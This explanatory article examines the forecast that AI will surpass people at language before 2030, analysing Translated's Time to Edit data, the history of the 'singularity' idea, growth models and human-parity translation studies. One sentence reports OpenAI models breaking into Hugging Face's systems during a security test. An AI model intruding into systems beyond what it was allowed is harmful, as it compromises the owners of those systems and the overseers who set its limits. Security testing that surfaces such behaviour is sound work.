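# The claim that AI will surpass its human makers in language before 2030, and the idea of a technological singularity

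## What is claimed for 2030, and what "singularity" means

The technological singularity is a hypothetical point at which technological change, usually driven by machine intelligence, becomes too fast or too strange for people to predict or follow. The idea dates from the 1950s. It made the news again after December 2022, when Translated, a translation company in Rome, announced that it could predict when "singularity in AI" would arrive from the time professionals take to correct machine translations. Its trend line pointed to a date before 2030. Popular retellings turned this into a prediction that before 2030 AI will understand language better than the people who program it, and that a singularity will follow.

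The meaning of "singularity" shifted several times between the company's report and the press coverage. In Translated's *This Is the Speed at Which We Are Approaching Singularity in AI*, it is the moment when top professionals take no longer to check a machine's translation than a colleague's that needs no edits. The press release, which appeared as MultiLingual's *Translated Measured the Speed to Singularity in AI Using Trends in MT* (2022), gave it a much broader meaning, the point at which "AI will equal human intelligence". TNW's *AI translation firm unveils ‘world-first’ timeline to singularity* (2023) put the milestone at "a perfect translation". PC Gamer's *Machine translation startup predicts humanity's impending obsolescence* said that AI would match human translators within a decade and that the technological singularity would probably come next. Black (2023), in *AI singularity*,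 described the general idea as artificial intelligence overtaking that of "its human creators". OKDiario's *This singularity could arrive in just four years* was still retelling the story in March 2026.

Marco Trombetti, Translated's chief executive, had made a much narrower prediction. He told TNW that he expected machines to beat top human translators within the decade in at least the ten biggest languages, on texts of average difficulty, but that this might never happen for some rare languages and subjects.

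### Four claims in one

The popular prediction runs together at least four claims:

1. AI matches people at language tasks.
2. AI outdoes its makers at their own work, which is programming and research.
3. AI speeds up AI research.
4. That speed-up feeds on itself, so that faster research yields better AI, which makes research faster again.

These claims describe four levels of progress, and reaching one does not guarantee reaching the next. Judges can test whether AI matches people at language by comparing translations. Testing whether it outdoes its makers requires comparing it with programmers and researchers on the same tasks. Testing whether research has sped up requires measuring the pace of work across whole companies. Whether that speed-up reinforces itself depends on how much each round of improvement adds to the next.

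Translated argues that progress in translation is a sign of progress towards general intelligence. It says that translation requires an accurate model of reality more than any other narrow task does, and that many AI researchers regard solving it as the closest thing to building artificial general intelligence (AI that can do roughly any intellectual work a person can). The argument has some merit, since a translator often has to know how the world works to tell what an ambiguous sentence means. But a translator starts from a finished text, and somebody else has already decided what was worth writing and whether it was true. A researcher has to pick the question, design the experiment and notice when the idea was wrong. Trombetti said in January 2023 that machine translation had already passed his mark in some specialised domains and a few languages, but the engines that passed it were still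 only translation engines.

An AI that beats its makers at their own work also does not necessarily make that work go faster. In *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement*, Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues (2026) distinguish research that AI *could* automate from research that companies *have* automated. Even when AI makes improvements as good as a human researcher's at the same cost, slow adoption or regulation may keep people in the job. If writing code takes half the time of a research project and waiting for experiments takes the other half, an AI that writes all the code instantly makes the project twice as fast, and further coding skill cannot speed it up any more. In *What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?*, Chan, Winter and colleagues (2026) list real waits such as training runs of three months or more. They also note that success on benchmarks (standard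 sets of test problems) can fail to raise productivity in actual work.

Most of the serious disagreement is about whether a speed-up in AI research would feed on itself. Tools have long helped people make better tools. Computer chips, as Chan and colleagues point out, run the software that engineers use to design the next chips, yet chip-making has needed ever more research effort to keep up its pace. If AI doubled the speed of AI research once and then stopped helping, progress would be twice as fast but steady. For progress to keep accelerating, each improvement has to add enough research power to outweigh the growing difficulty of finding the next one. Cunningham and colleagues call this *self-sustaining acceleration*, and they apply the term only if AI progress would speed up even when the number of human researchers and the supply of computing power stayed fixed.

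*Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (2026) assumes that some version of the loop already runs inside AI companies, and asks whether it is strong enough to sustain itself. *What Improves, Who Drives It* (2026) cautions that AI systems could get measurably better at improving AI over several generations without any lasting acceleration, because returns may diminish and checking each new system may take more resources.

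The claims need not come true in order. An AI that translated a rare language badly could still greatly help a laboratory working in English and Python. So if Translated's forecast failed, we would learn little about whether AI can speed up its own development.

### Human language, code, and the model behind both

"Better than its programmers at language" has two readings. If it means human language, the comparison is odd, because most people who build AI read about as well as other educated adults. Translated's standard, the best professional translators, is much higher. An AI could read Portuguese better than every engineer who built it and still make mistakes that a translator in Lisbon would catch.

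If "language" means programming languages, AI's makers are the experts, and surpassing them bears directly on whether AI can do their work. In *AI is Now Smarter than Me*, the programmer geohot (2026) reported on 30 November that OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra was the first model to exceed him at small blocks of code, and that it often writes a better solution than he would. He also found that Google's Gemini Neon outperforms him at writing kernels, the short, heavily tuned routines that run on graphics chips and do most of the arithmetic in AI. This is one programmer's report, and it concerns what he calls "micro" (a video-game term for fine control of small actions), which is a different skill from deciding what to build.

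The same kind of program handles both sorts of language. A *language model* takes a stretch of text and assigns a probability to every possible next piece, usually a word or part of a word. To write, it selects a piece, adds it to the text and repeats. It calculates the probabilities with a neural network, a very long chain of arithmetic whose results depend on billions of adjustable numbers, or *parameters*.

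Developers set those numbers mainly through *pretraining*. They run the network over vast amounts of text, compare its predictions with the piece that actually came next, and adjust the parameters slightly so that the right piece would have received a higher probability. If the text reads "she poured the tea into the" and the next word is "cup", a model that gave "cup" one chance in two did better than a model that gave it one chance in eight. *Pretraining loss* averages this kind of error over text the model has not seen, and lower is better. The procedure is the same for human languages and computer code. Companies then train the model further. In mathematics and programming, for instance, the model attempts problems, and training strengthens whatever led to the attempts that passed a check.

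After training, a model's parameters stay fixed. In 2026 OpenAI's models broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, during a security test. An article from the University of Sydney points out that the models were identical before and after the break-in and had learned nothing from it. Making a smarter model requires another training run, with new data, tens of thousands of specialist chips and a great deal of energy. This is a fair objection to the idea of a machine rewriting its own mind overnight, but a weaker one to the idea that each generation of models could help build the next. The article grants that models already generate training data and write some of the software around them.

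### Where the word comes from

The earliest known use of the term is in an obituary, *John von Neumann 1903-1957*, by the mathematician Stanislaw Ulam (1958). Ulam recalled a conversation with his friend about the ever faster progress of technology, which seemed to be leading to "some essential singularity in the history of the race", after which human life could not go on in its familiar form. The sentence is Ulam's summary, and he does not make clear which of them chose the word. Both would have known its technical meaning. In complex analysis, a branch of mathematics, an essential singularity is a point near which a function comes arbitrarily close to every possible value. That meaning fits a loss of predictability better than it fits machines of infinite intelligence, and the passage does not mention machine intelligence.

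Vernor Vinge, a mathematician and science-fiction writer, brought machine intelligence into the idea of the singularity. His *Miscellaneous nonfiction, and a bibliography* lists a January 1983 opinion piece in *Omni* magazine as his first use of the idea in print. Most later writers go back to *The Coming Technological Singularity* (Vinge, 1993), a talk he gave at a NASA-sponsored symposium. In it he quoted Ulam's recollection but disagreed with von Neumann's view, because von Neumann seemed to have ordinary progress in mind, whereas for Vinge "the superhumanity is the essence of the Singularity". He took the idea of runaway improvement from the statistician I. J. Good, who had argued in 1965 that a machine better than people at everything would also be better at designing machines.

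Vinge saw four ways to create greater-than-human intelligence: computers that "wake up", large networks that do so together with their users, very close links between people and computers, and biological improvement of the human brain. He knew that AI enthusiasts had spent thirty years promising results within the next thirty, so he gave specific dates for its creation: "I'll be surprised if this event occurs before 2005 or after 2030." He based them mainly on the steady improvement of computer hardware. Translated's trend line reaches its target at about the end of Vinge's window, but this is a coincidence, since it extrapolates editing times and predicts a different event.

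He also considered how he might be wrong. If single neurons compute far more than most people supposed, the hardware of 1993 could have been ten orders of magnitude less powerful than a brain. In that case, he wrote, hardware progress would level off in the early 2000s, and the world would have very powerful machines that never "woke up".

By 2007, the word "singularity" was in wide use and had several meanings. Eliezer Yudkowsky (2007), a writer on AI risk, distinguished three schools of thought, each with a modest core claim and a strong one.

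*Accelerating change*, which he associated with the inventor Ray Kurzweil, is the view that new technology speeds up further progress, so the recent past is a poor guide to how much will change. In its strong form, the view is that progress follows curves smooth enough to predict when a given invention will arrive.

*Event horizon* is Vinge's idea. Every advance so far has come from human brains, and a future shaped by better minds would be different in kind. The strong form makes that future absolutely unpredictable: to know where the chess computer Deep Blue would move, one would have to play as well as Deep Blue. (One could still have bet on it to win.)

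The *intelligence explosion* is Good's idea, and Yudkowsky holds it too. It describes a feedback loop in which minds improve minds. In the strong form, each improvement triggers, on average, more than one further improvement of similar size, as in a nuclear chain reaction, until intelligence reaches physical limits far above the human level.

Yudkowsky observed that the core claims support one another, while the strong ones tend to conflict. Anyone who extends today's hardware curve to 2099 is forecasting past an event horizon, and is also assuming that smarter-than-human designers would not change the curve's slope. The popular 2030 prediction has the same problem. It extends a steady line to a date, in the manner of accelerating change, and then has an intelligence explosion follow, though the line tracks only editing times and does not describe a self-improvement loop.

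People still use the word in different ways. Axios' *AI's architects say the next era of human history is here* (2026) quotes OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, as saying "We are now, like, in the singularity", and Elon Musk as saying much the same, while Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind placed the world in its "foothills". Axios defines the singularity as the moment machines begin to accelerate their own evolution. Altman has a case by that standard, although the article adds that people still choose the research goals, validate the results and oversee the computing infrastructure. In *Sorry, Sam and Elon, we have not reached the Singularity*, the cognitive scientist Gary Marcus objected that none of these executives had defined the term. He considered several definitions, including technology beyond human control, people merging with AI, a future nobody can foresee and Good's machine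 that surpasses every human at everything, and concluded that none had been met. Much of this disagreement is about definitions, since AI can be speeding up AI research, as Axios describes, without being anywhere near Good's machine.

### Exponential and hyperbolic growth

Vinge's term "singularity" also has a stricter mathematical meaning, in which a quantity becomes infinite at a definite date. Whether that can happen depends on how the quantity grows.

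Exponential growth is growth in proportion to size, which means the doubling time is constant. The computer scientist Ed Felten, in CITP's *Why the Singularity is Not a Singularity*, gives the example of a bank account that earns 1% a year and so doubles about every 70 years, whether it holds ten dollars or ten million. Moore's law, the rule of thumb that computing capacity doubles about every 18 months, also describes exponential growth. Such growth can be very fast, but it never reaches infinity, and no date on the curve is special.

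In hyperbolic growth, each doubling takes less time than the one before, and the times shrink so quickly that their total is finite. Forethought's *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions* (2026) illustrates this with a toy model that Ray Solomonoff, one of the founders of AI research, published in 1985. In the model, AI researchers running on computers do all the work of making computers faster. The first doubling of speed takes them two years. They now think twice as fast, so the second takes one year, the third six months, and so on. The sum 2 + 1 + ½ + ¼ + … is 4, so infinitely many doublings fit into four years.

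| Speed, compared with the start | Time taken if every doubling takes 2 years | Time taken if each doubling takes half as long as the one before |
|---|---|---|
| 2 times | 2 years | 2 years |
| 4 times | 4 years | 3 years |
| 8 times | 6 years | 3.5 years |
| 16 times | 8 years | 3.75 years |
| 1,024 times | 20 years | 4 years less about 34 hours |

The speeds in the right-hand column follow the formula 4/(4 − *t*), where *t* is in years. The formula has no value at *t* = 4. For the first two years, nobody could tell the two processes apart by their doublings alone.

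Shrinking doubling times do not by themselves produce a singularity. If the doublings took 2 years, then 1, then two-thirds of a year, then half a year (2 divided by 1, 2, 3, 4 and so on), the hundredth would come after a little over ten years, but the total time would grow without limit, so there would be no final date. Forethought adds that AI improves in steps, and that if every step takes at least some minimum time, such as the time to train a model, only finitely many steps fit before any given date. Growth could still outrun every exponential, but it could not become infinite. People who use hyperbolic models generally expect reality to depart from them before the critical date.

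Felten doubted even the milder possibility because, he wrote, virtually nothing in nature or society grows faster than exponentially over time. Paul Christiano, an AI researcher, replied in the comments that human population once did, with its growth rate rising from about 0.001% a year to 0.01%, then 0.1%, then 1%. He agreed that no growth rate can rise forever, but argued that if economic growth rose to something like 10% or 100% a year, most people would call that a singularity, whether or not it met the mathematical definition.

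Researchers disagree in much the same way about what "intelligence explosion" means. The term usually refers to a feedback loop in which AI improves AI, so that each improvement makes the next one come sooner. Cunningham and colleagues reserve it for capabilities that go to infinity in finite time. Chan and colleagues apply it whenever AI compresses years of progress into months. A single jump to ten times today's pace would meet their definition even if progress never accelerated again, because five years of progress would take six months.

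## The translation data behind the 2030 date

Translated made its forecast by drawing a downward-sloping straight line through translators' average editing times between 2015 and 2022 and extending it to the company's target. The forecast does not involve exponential or hyperbolic growth.

### Time to Edit

The timings come from Matecat, an online editor for translators that began as an EU-funded research project. It divides a document into segments, usually sentences, and provides a machine translation of each one. The software records how long the translator takes to check each suggestion and correct it where necessary. Trombetti told Slator (2022), a news service for the translation industry, that this includes any time the translator spends on a segment when returning to it later.

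*Time to Edit* (TTE) is the total time a translator spends on a segment divided by the number of words in the original. A translator who spends 20 seconds on a ten-word sentence and later returns to it for another 5 has a TTE of 2.5 seconds per word.

Translated prefers this measure to automatic scores such as BLEU, which compare the wording of a machine translation with that of a reference translation. A single wrong character barely affects such a score, but a translator may need a long time to notice it and work out what the sentence should mean. Trombetti told Slator that automatic scores had worked well while machine translation was bad but had become too coarse to detect further improvement.

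The study covered more than 2 billion edits by 136,000 freelancers, though Trombetti says 10,000 people produced 90% of the data. The suggestions came from Google's statistical system in 2015–2016, then from Google's neural network. From 2018, they came increasingly from ModernMT, Translated's own engine, which learns from a translator's corrections during the job. TTE averaged about 3.5 seconds per word in 2015 and about 2 seconds in 2022.

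The target is 1 second per word. Trombetti said translators need about that long to approve a perfect translation, or ten seconds for a typical sentence. Translated defined "singularity" as the moment when machine translation reaches this level.

He also gave Slator a less demanding definition, under which singularity arrives when editing a machine's translation takes less time than editing a colleague's. By Translated's count, a machine translation still contains about 10 errors per thousand words after a top translator has corrected it. If a colleague's draft has about as many errors, checking it must take somewhat more than 1 second per word, and the trend line would reach that time sooner.

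The company's internal test was much stricter than the public definition, which required only that editing time halve. Trombetti wanted fewer than 5 minor errors per thousand words, delivered within half a second, for less than a thousandth of the price of human translation. Machine translations in 2022 typically had about 50 errors per thousand words, so errors had to fall by nine-tenths.

### Two dates from the same two points

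TTE fell by 1.5 seconds in seven years, or about 0.21 seconds a year. At that rate, the remaining one-second drop would take 4.7 years, so TTE would reach its target around 2027. MultiLingual's *Research from Translated projects that MT is nearing human-like levels of performance* likewise gave 2027 or 2028. It also put the rate of decline at just over a tenth of a second a year, which would delay the date until the early 2030s. That rate looks like a mistake, because the article's figures (about 3 seconds in 2017, just over 2 in 2022) imply nearly twice as much.

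A straight line cannot describe TTE for long, however. Extended a little further, it reaches zero around 2031, when translators would be checking sentences in no time at all. If a perfect translation takes 1 second per word to approve, the part that better engines can remove is the gap above 1 second. That gap shrank from 2.5 seconds to 1.0, a fall of 60% in seven years. If it keeps shrinking by the same proportion, about 12% a year, then

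TTE = 1 + 2.5 × 0.4^((year − 2015)/7).

This curve passes through the same two measurements but never quite reaches 1 second. A gap of 0.1 seconds remains until about 2040.

| Year | TTE if it falls in a straight line | TTE if the gap above 1 second shrinks by a constant proportion |
|---|---|---|
| 2015 | 3.5 | 3.5 |
| 2017 | 3.1 | 2.9 |
| 2022 | 2.0 | 2.0 |
| 2026 | 1.1 | 1.6 |
| 2027 | about 1 | 1.5 |
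| 2040 | – | 1.1 |

Between 2015 and 2022, the line and the curve are never more than 0.17 seconds apart, and MultiLingual's figure of about 3 seconds for 2017 falls between them. Translated, which has the full data, calls the trend "surprisingly linear". This is some evidence for the line over the years the data covers, but much weaker evidence about what happens close to the target, where the line and the curve diverge.

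There is good reason to expect progress to slow, because engines usually stop making easy mistakes before hard ones. According to TNW, the researchers had expected it to slow near the end. Trombetti told Slator that he saw no plateau and expected productivity to double again within about five years. But in MultiLingual's *The approaching singularity*, he acknowledged that the problem might get more complex as the target came nearer, and might take more years.

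### What the choice of data does to the trend

Translated removed every sentence that the translator left unchanged, saying that such sentences provide no information about TTE. This reason is odd, because Trombetti's argument to Slator for timing translators was partly that even if two translations need no edits, an awkward one may take longer to approve.

The filter probably hides progress. Suppose five sentences in ten need correcting, at 3 seconds per word, and the other five pass at 1 second per word. The average is 2 seconds. If a better engine leaves only two that need correcting, still at 3 seconds, the overall average falls to 1.4, but the average for corrected sentences stays at 3. Phrase's *Where Machine Beats Memory in Translation Speed*, which analyses another software company's editing data, keeps untouched segments for this reason. With them included, its averages fell from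 4.8 seconds to 3.6, "which reflects the improvement".

The target is also inconsistent with the trend, because the 1-second level is the time it takes to approve a sentence without changing it, while every sentence in the trend needed at least one change. The trend can reach that level only if making the change takes no time. The mismatch may be modest, since editors spend much of their time reading and judging. In *Time Is Effort*, Vadehra (2025) studied people correcting grammar and found that deciding whether a sentence needed correction was among the factors that most affected editing time.

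Translated also dropped sentences that took more than 10 seconds per word, because they suggested an interruption or unusual difficulty. Bad engines produce more unusable suggestions than good ones, so this cut probably lowered the 2015 average more than the 2022 average and made the improvement look smaller than it was. But near the target, if an engine translates most sentences well and a few very badly, removing the bad ones makes the remaining improvement look easier than it is.

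The choice of languages made the date look closer. Translated kept only jobs into English, French, German, Spanish, Italian and Portuguese, for which engines have vast amounts of training text. Most other languages probably had a higher TTE in 2022 and would take longer to reach 1 second. Even Trombetti's cautious forecast goes beyond these six, because it covers the ten biggest languages, which include Chinese.

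Leaving out large customers had the reverse effect, because their jobs use customised engines, and Translated says that TTE on those jobs is far better than average. The company also left out sentences that matched something in a *translation memory*, a store of earlier translations, and conversions between variants of one language, such as British and American English. These exclusions made TTE in 2022 look worse than it was in much of the company's daily work. Their effect on the slope is unclear, because customised engines might have improved faster or slower than ordinary ones.

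The translators' freedom to choose their engine matters more for the slope. When a translator switched from Google's engine to ModernMT, their editing time could drop even if neither engine had improved. By 2022 almost all of them preferred ModernMT, so further switching could save little more time, and a line that includes the earlier savings is too steep to predict future gains. Gradual switching may also explain why the line is so smooth. Translated had expected a sudden drop in editing time with each new kind of engine, and suggested that none appeared because translators upgraded at different times.

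In *The march towards AI singularity and why it matters*, published by Translated's research centre, Imminent, the company's Kirti Vashee adds that translators used machine translation only when it was useful. If they tried it on harder texts as it improved, average editing time would have fallen more slowly than quality rose.

A better editing tool or a change in the translators could also have reduced editing times without any improvement in AI. Translated replies that the tool's effect is small compared with a typical TTE, and that the time needed to approve perfect translations stayed stable. This is a good reply, because approval times should also have fallen if the software had sped up everything or translators had learned to read faster. But translators could still have become quicker at repairing machine translations, and the 10,000 regular users had years of practice. The company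 also says that the error rate in their finished work did not change significantly. That makes carelessness an unlikely explanation, but it doesn't show how much of the speed came from experience.

Errors that are hard to find are a further problem for interpreting TTE, and one that has become more important since 2022. Colliander (2026), in *AI översätter en biljon ord i månaden*, reports experts' warnings that the more natural AI text sounds, the harder it is to find the errors that matter. Translated calls this the "fluency trap" in *What Changes for Translators When AI Handles the First Draft*. If an editor misses a mistake, the editing takes less time and TTE falls as if the translation had been better. Editors who know about the trap may read more slowly, which raises TTE even when the translation has improved. To interpret a TTE from 2026, one would also need to know how many errors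 remained after editing.

Translated sells machine translation, and it chose the measure, the filters and the target. Its press release paired the forecast with a prediction of ten times more demand for professional translation and a hundred times more for machine translation. This commercial interest is a good reason for outsiders to analyse the timings. But several of the filters worked against the company's claim, which suggests it did not rig the chart. The improvement from 2015 to 2022 was very probably real. The date is much less certain, because it depends on the last second being as easy to remove as the earlier ones.

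### Steady gains from exploding inputs

Translated's first hypothesis for the straight line is that each unit of progress needs exponentially more resources than the one before, and that the industry has supplied them. This can be written as TTE = *a* − *b* × log(resources). If resources grow by a constant percentage each year, their logarithm rises by a constant amount each year, and TTE falls in a straight line.

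The company lists three resources: computing power, which it says doubles every two years; the number of words translated, which grows by 6.2% a year; and the efficiency of algorithms, which improved 44-fold between 2012 and 2019. At that rate, computing power grows about 11-fold in seven years. Multiplying this by the 44-fold gain in efficiency gives a roughly 500-fold increase in *effective compute*, the computing power used in training multiplied by the gains from better algorithms. On these assumptions, a 500-fold increase in effective compute cut the time by 1.5 seconds, and cutting the remaining second would require a further increase of about 60-fold.

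The hypothesis is plausible for part of the range, but with enough computing power the formula gives a TTE of zero, so it must fail somewhere above that. The growth rates also describe the technology industry in general, and Translated does not show that resources for the engines in Matecat grew at those rates. Trombetti told Slator that one input, data from the web, could no longer improve machine translation: "We've reached the plateau there."

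In Imminent, Vashee instead says the gains depend heavily on ModernMT's ability to learn from expert corrections and on the efficiency of Translated's production system. He says that public engines cannot easily replicate this rate of improvement. If he is right, the line mostly measures how well one company combined its software with its translators, and is a poor guide to how fast AI in general is improving.

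### Whether translation stands in for intelligence

Even a perfect forecast of TTE would be evidence about general intelligence only if the two are related. The company argues that they are because translation requires a model of reality. Trombetti also told TNW that machine translation is a good predictor of what comes next in AI. This has some historical support, since researchers invented the transformer, the type of neural network behind ChatGPT, for translation.

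*What does it mean to translate*, in the University of Bologna's Unibo Magazine, objects that these systems produce text by "an entirely alien process of numerical transformations" that bears little resemblance to how people produce language. This is a weak objection to a forecast about ability, because an alien process can still produce a correct translation.

Translated's own recent results are a better objection. In *The world’s most reliable AI translator*, the company describes Lara 3, released in 2026, as a language model trained exclusively for translation. It reports that professional translators in blind tests preferred Lara 3's output to that of two leading general-purpose models, OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol and Anthropic's Claude Fable 5. According to Translated's *Lara 3 Overview* (2026), the model also runs 23 times faster than Fable 5 at about a quarter of the cost. If translation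 were the closest thing to general intelligence, the more generally able model should translate better. The translators' preference for a cheaper, specialized model suggests that a system can become excellent at translation without the other abilities that make up general intelligence.

Translation also no longer leads the field as it did in 2017. According to Translated's *Introducing Lara 3* (2026), the industry has built its translation engines since 2022 by specialising large language models. Progress in translation now follows advances in general-purpose AI at least as much as it predicts them.

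### What Translated has published since

Trombetti repeated the forecast to the Italian parliament in November 2023. He said that within the decade machines would translate the main languages so well that almost none of his translators could improve the result (Trombetti, 2023). He gave no new figures for editing time.

A year later Translated launched Lara, the predecessor of Lara 3, and announced an error rate of 2.4 per thousand words in *The Power of Languages* (2024). Taken alone, that rate would pass the error limit in Trombetti's private test of 2022, but the company still described "language singularity" as something to approach. Translated's *A Comprehensive Assessment of Lara's Translation Capabilities* tracked progress towards that goal in errors per thousand words and compared Lara with the company's median translators and its top 1%. The texts for that comparison were chats,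 customer reviews and product descriptions, so the 50 errors of 2022 and the 2.4 of 2024 can't be treated as a single trend.

The definition of singularity had also changed. Translated's *The Future of AI Translation* defines it as output indistinguishable from a top human translator's and doesn't mention seconds per word. This is arguably a better standard, since it concerns the translation rather than the editor's speed. But with the new definition, Translated can no longer show whether its old forecast is on course.

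Translated also reported that, at Lara's launch, at least two of three professional translators judged 65% of its sentences suitable for professional use. For Lara 3, the company says that translators rated 82% of the output "perfect" across 21 languages, although its overview describes a vote between only "Good" and "Bad". The sentences and languages differ, so the rise from 65% to 82% is not a measured trend either. Even at 82%, more than one sentence in six falls short, so Lara 3 is still some way from producing translations that almost no translator can improve.

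Translated's use of computing power allows a rough check on the resource hypothesis. The company trained Lara with 1.2 million hours on graphics chips and planned to use 20 million in 2025, 17 times as many. By the formula above, that increase alone should cut TTE by about 0.7 seconds, more than three years' progress at the old rate. In December 2025, however, Translated's *Translation and the Limits of Today’s AI* (2025), an outline of a talk by Trombetti, listed among its topics why "recent improvements are slowing, even as models grow larger and more expensive". The talk was about the design of most modern language models and not specifically about TTE, but such a slowdown is hard to reconcile with a law by which growing resources keep the gains steady.

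Seven months later the company announced the largest improvement in quality between any two generations of Lara, and credited a new training method. Earlier engines learned to copy one reference translation for each sentence. During training, Lara 3 also generates several translations of its own. An automatic evaluator modelled on professional reviewers assesses them, and training reinforces the better ones. The slowdown may therefore have been due to training only by imitation, rather than a limit of machine translation itself.

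None of this settles whether TTE has kept falling in a straight line. Translated still refers to a linear decline over more than a decade, but appears not to have published an updated average. An average for 2026 would be very informative, because the straight line predicts about 1.1 seconds per word and the flattening curve about 1.6, a far wider gap than at any point between 2015 and 2022.

### How the claim changed in the press

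The confusion between translation and AI in general began with the company. In its press release, Translated (2022) wrote of "singularity in artificial intelligence (AI)" and, two sentences later, of "the singularity in translation". Trombetti told Slator that he meant to predict singularity "in general, not just in the language", but the company also wrote in the press release that machines would never replace humans.

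Newspapers and websites repeated the singularity claim but left out the reassurance. Protothema's *Humanity may reach Singularity within just 7 years, trend shows* (2023), a Greek outlet's reprint of a widely copied story, defined singularity as AI escaping human control. It also said the study measured how accurately AI could translate *speech* compared with a human, but the study had timed people editing text. The seven years probably came from the promise of "within this decade", which is an outer limit; the trend line pointed to 2027. A day later, *Inteligencia artificial alcanzará singularidad y autonomía pronto* (2023), from the Mexican outlet MVS, announced that AI would soon reach "singularity and autonomy" and was about to master human language, though editing times don't measure autonomy. PC Gamer's headline was about human obsolescence, but its writer was more sceptical and doubted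 that better language models could predict a technological singularity.

Later coverage dropped the 2030 date. In March 2024 the writer Julie Hambleton still gave the company's possible timeline as seven years, which by then meant 2031. Rolling Out (2025) presented TTE as a way to track AI's progress toward human-level accuracy, and suggested that success in translation could signal the kind of adaptable intelligence "once thought to be uniquely human".

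OKDiario updated the countdown to four years in March 2026, but reported that editing "today" takes "closer to 2 seconds" per word, which is the 2022 figure. If that were still current, editing would have become no faster in more than three years, and the straight-line trend would already have failed. The article probably repeated the old number. It did warn that near-human translation is not general intelligence, and that the trend does not prove machines are about to outthink humanity.

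## Tests of language understanding against people

Time to Edit measures how much work a translator must do to fix a machine's output, but it does not show whether the translator would have done better alone. To test that, researchers have people and machines translate the same texts and ask judges to rate the translations.

### Microsoft's claim of human parity

In March 2018, Microsoft announced that its system had matched professional translators. *Achieving Human Parity on Automatic Chinese to English News Translation* (Hassan, Aue and colleagues, 2018) defined *human parity* as a result in which judges find no statistically significant difference in quality between machine and human work. Bilingual crowd workers scored translations of news articles from a standard test, one sentence at a time. The system reached parity with the professionals and did significantly better than non-professional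 translators hired online.

*Has Machine Translation Achieved Human Parity?* (Läubli, Sennrich and Volk, 2018) contradicted the claim about five months later. It compared Microsoft's output with professional translations again, this time with professional translators as judges, who saw either single sentences or whole documents. Asked which version of a sentence better conveyed the original, they chose the machine's 50% of the time and the human's 41%, a gap small enough to be chance. With whole documents, they chose the human's 52% of the time and the machine's 37%, a statistically significant gap. They preferred the human translators' English in both cases.

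The difference arises because some errors don't show in a single sentence. Microsoft's system translated each sentence separately, so it could give a company one name in the first paragraph and another in the third. Each sentence would look fine, but the article would confuse its readers. Parity held only when raters judged sentences in isolation, which is not how people read the news.

### Fifteen language pairs in 2025

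The Conference on Machine Translation, known as WMT, runs an annual contest that has since switched to translating whole documents. Kocmi, Artemova and colleagues (2025), in *Findings of the WMT25 General Machine Translation Shared Task*, also used a program to select the most difficult news articles, speech transcripts and social media threads. Translation agencies supplied human translations for 15 language pairs. For 13 of those pairs, judges marked every error as minor or major and then scored each passage from 0 to 100.

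| Translation | Human score | Best machine's score | Judges |
|---|---|---|---|
| English to Icelandic | 87.5 | 77.6 | Professional translators |
| English to Estonian | 83.1 | 78.8 | Professional translators |
| English to Japanese | 89.2 | 85.8 | Professional translators or linguists |
| English to Egyptian Arabic | 78.5 | 77.0 | Selected crowd workers |
| English to Maasai | 9.6 | 9.8 | Selected crowd workers |
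| English to Bhojpuri | 92.6 | 94.9 | Selected crowd workers |
| Czech to Ukrainian | 90.1 | 92.9 | University linguists and students |
| English to Ukrainian | 87.3 | 90.3 | Selected crowd workers |
| English to Czech | 84.5 | 88.7 | University linguists and students |
| English to Serbian | 88.7 | 94.2 | Selected crowd workers |
| English to Chinese | 82.1 | 88.4 | Professional translators or linguists |
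| Czech to German | 82.8 | 90.7 | University linguists and students |
| English to Russian | 70.5 | 83.4 | Selected crowd workers |

In the other two pairs, professional translators only marked errors, and a formula converted the errors into a score. The human translation won from Japanese to Chinese and tied with two machines from English to Korean. Over all 15 pairs, the best machine beat the human translation in nine, tied in one and lost in five. Choosing the best of about 18 machines after the scores are known favours the machines, but only slightly here, because Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro alone matched or beat the human translation in ten pairs.

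The results differed by type of judge. In the six language pairs that professional translators or linguists judged, the human version won four and tied one. In the other nine, the machine won eight. The choice of languages explains part of this difference, since Icelandic and Estonian are small languages with relatively little text for machines to learn from. But the human version also won from English to Japanese and from Japanese to Chinese, and none of these is a small language. As in 2018, professionals may be finding faults that other readers miss. We can't tell from this contest, because no pair had both kinds of judge.

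The human translations were also not the best that people can produce. Kocmi and colleagues note that they do not necessarily get the careful revision that a published novel or a sworn legal translation would. The machines' largest win, in Russian, came against the human translation that an automatic check had rated lowest. Professionals working for ordinary clients also make mistakes. In a discussion on Language Log's *Machine translators vs. human translators*, a reader recalled Norwegian film subtitles that rendered an allusion to the proverb about a "faint heart" as a reference to a cardiac condition.

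For Serbian, a researcher with translation experience rechecked 40 documents. The original judges had overlooked nonexistent words and marked correct passages as errors, but Gemini still did better than the human translators. Across nine versions of each document, including the human one, only 15 passages had no errors. Gemini had translated seven of them and the human translators three. About 4% of the words in the human version were in especially natural, idiomatic passages, compared with 3.5% for Gemini.

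Surprisingly, literary texts received the highest scores. But the English source was two chapters of an amateur story posted online, which the organisers had not selected for difficulty. The organisers also suggest that scoring translations by counting errors can reward one that is technically correct but has lost the author's voice.

Judges disagree a good deal even about ordinary prose. In the 2025 contest, the correlation between judges' scores was 0.96 for Egyptian Arabic but only 0.23 for Chinese and 0.28 for Japanese, where 1 is perfect agreement. *Large Language Models for Machine Translation Quality Annotation* (2026) found that AI models sometimes agree with human judges more than the judges agree with one another. In both cases, agreement was too low by the usual standard to support even tentative conclusions. A lead of two or three points is therefore weak evidence that one translation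 is better.

### Languages with little text

The contest's results were mixed for languages in which little written text exists. Gemini beat the human version in Bhojpuri, a language with tens of millions of speakers in India and Nepal but few resources for training AI. In Icelandic, it scored ten points lower than the human version. Systems asked for Egyptian Arabic tended to write the standard Arabic of newspapers instead.

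Machine translations into Maasai, a language of Kenya and Tanzania, were largely unusable, and systems often wrote Swahili instead, which belongs to a different language family. The human translation also scored below 10, and the judges barely agreed with one another. The translator or the judges may have been poor, or they may have expected different varieties of Maasai. Whatever the reason, the machine's lead of 0.2 points does not show that AI has caught up with Maasai speakers.

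*Lost in Translation, Not in Confidence*, a November 2026 study, tested 25 models on Belebele, a set of multiple-choice questions about short passages. The models answered 98.8% of questions correctly in English and 94.1% in other languages when people had translated the questions. When a language model had translated them, the models answered 97.7% correctly. Machine translations probably stay closer to the English, which makes them easier for models than human translations. A developer who tests a model on machine-translated questions may therefore conclude that the gap between languages has almost closed when it hasn't.

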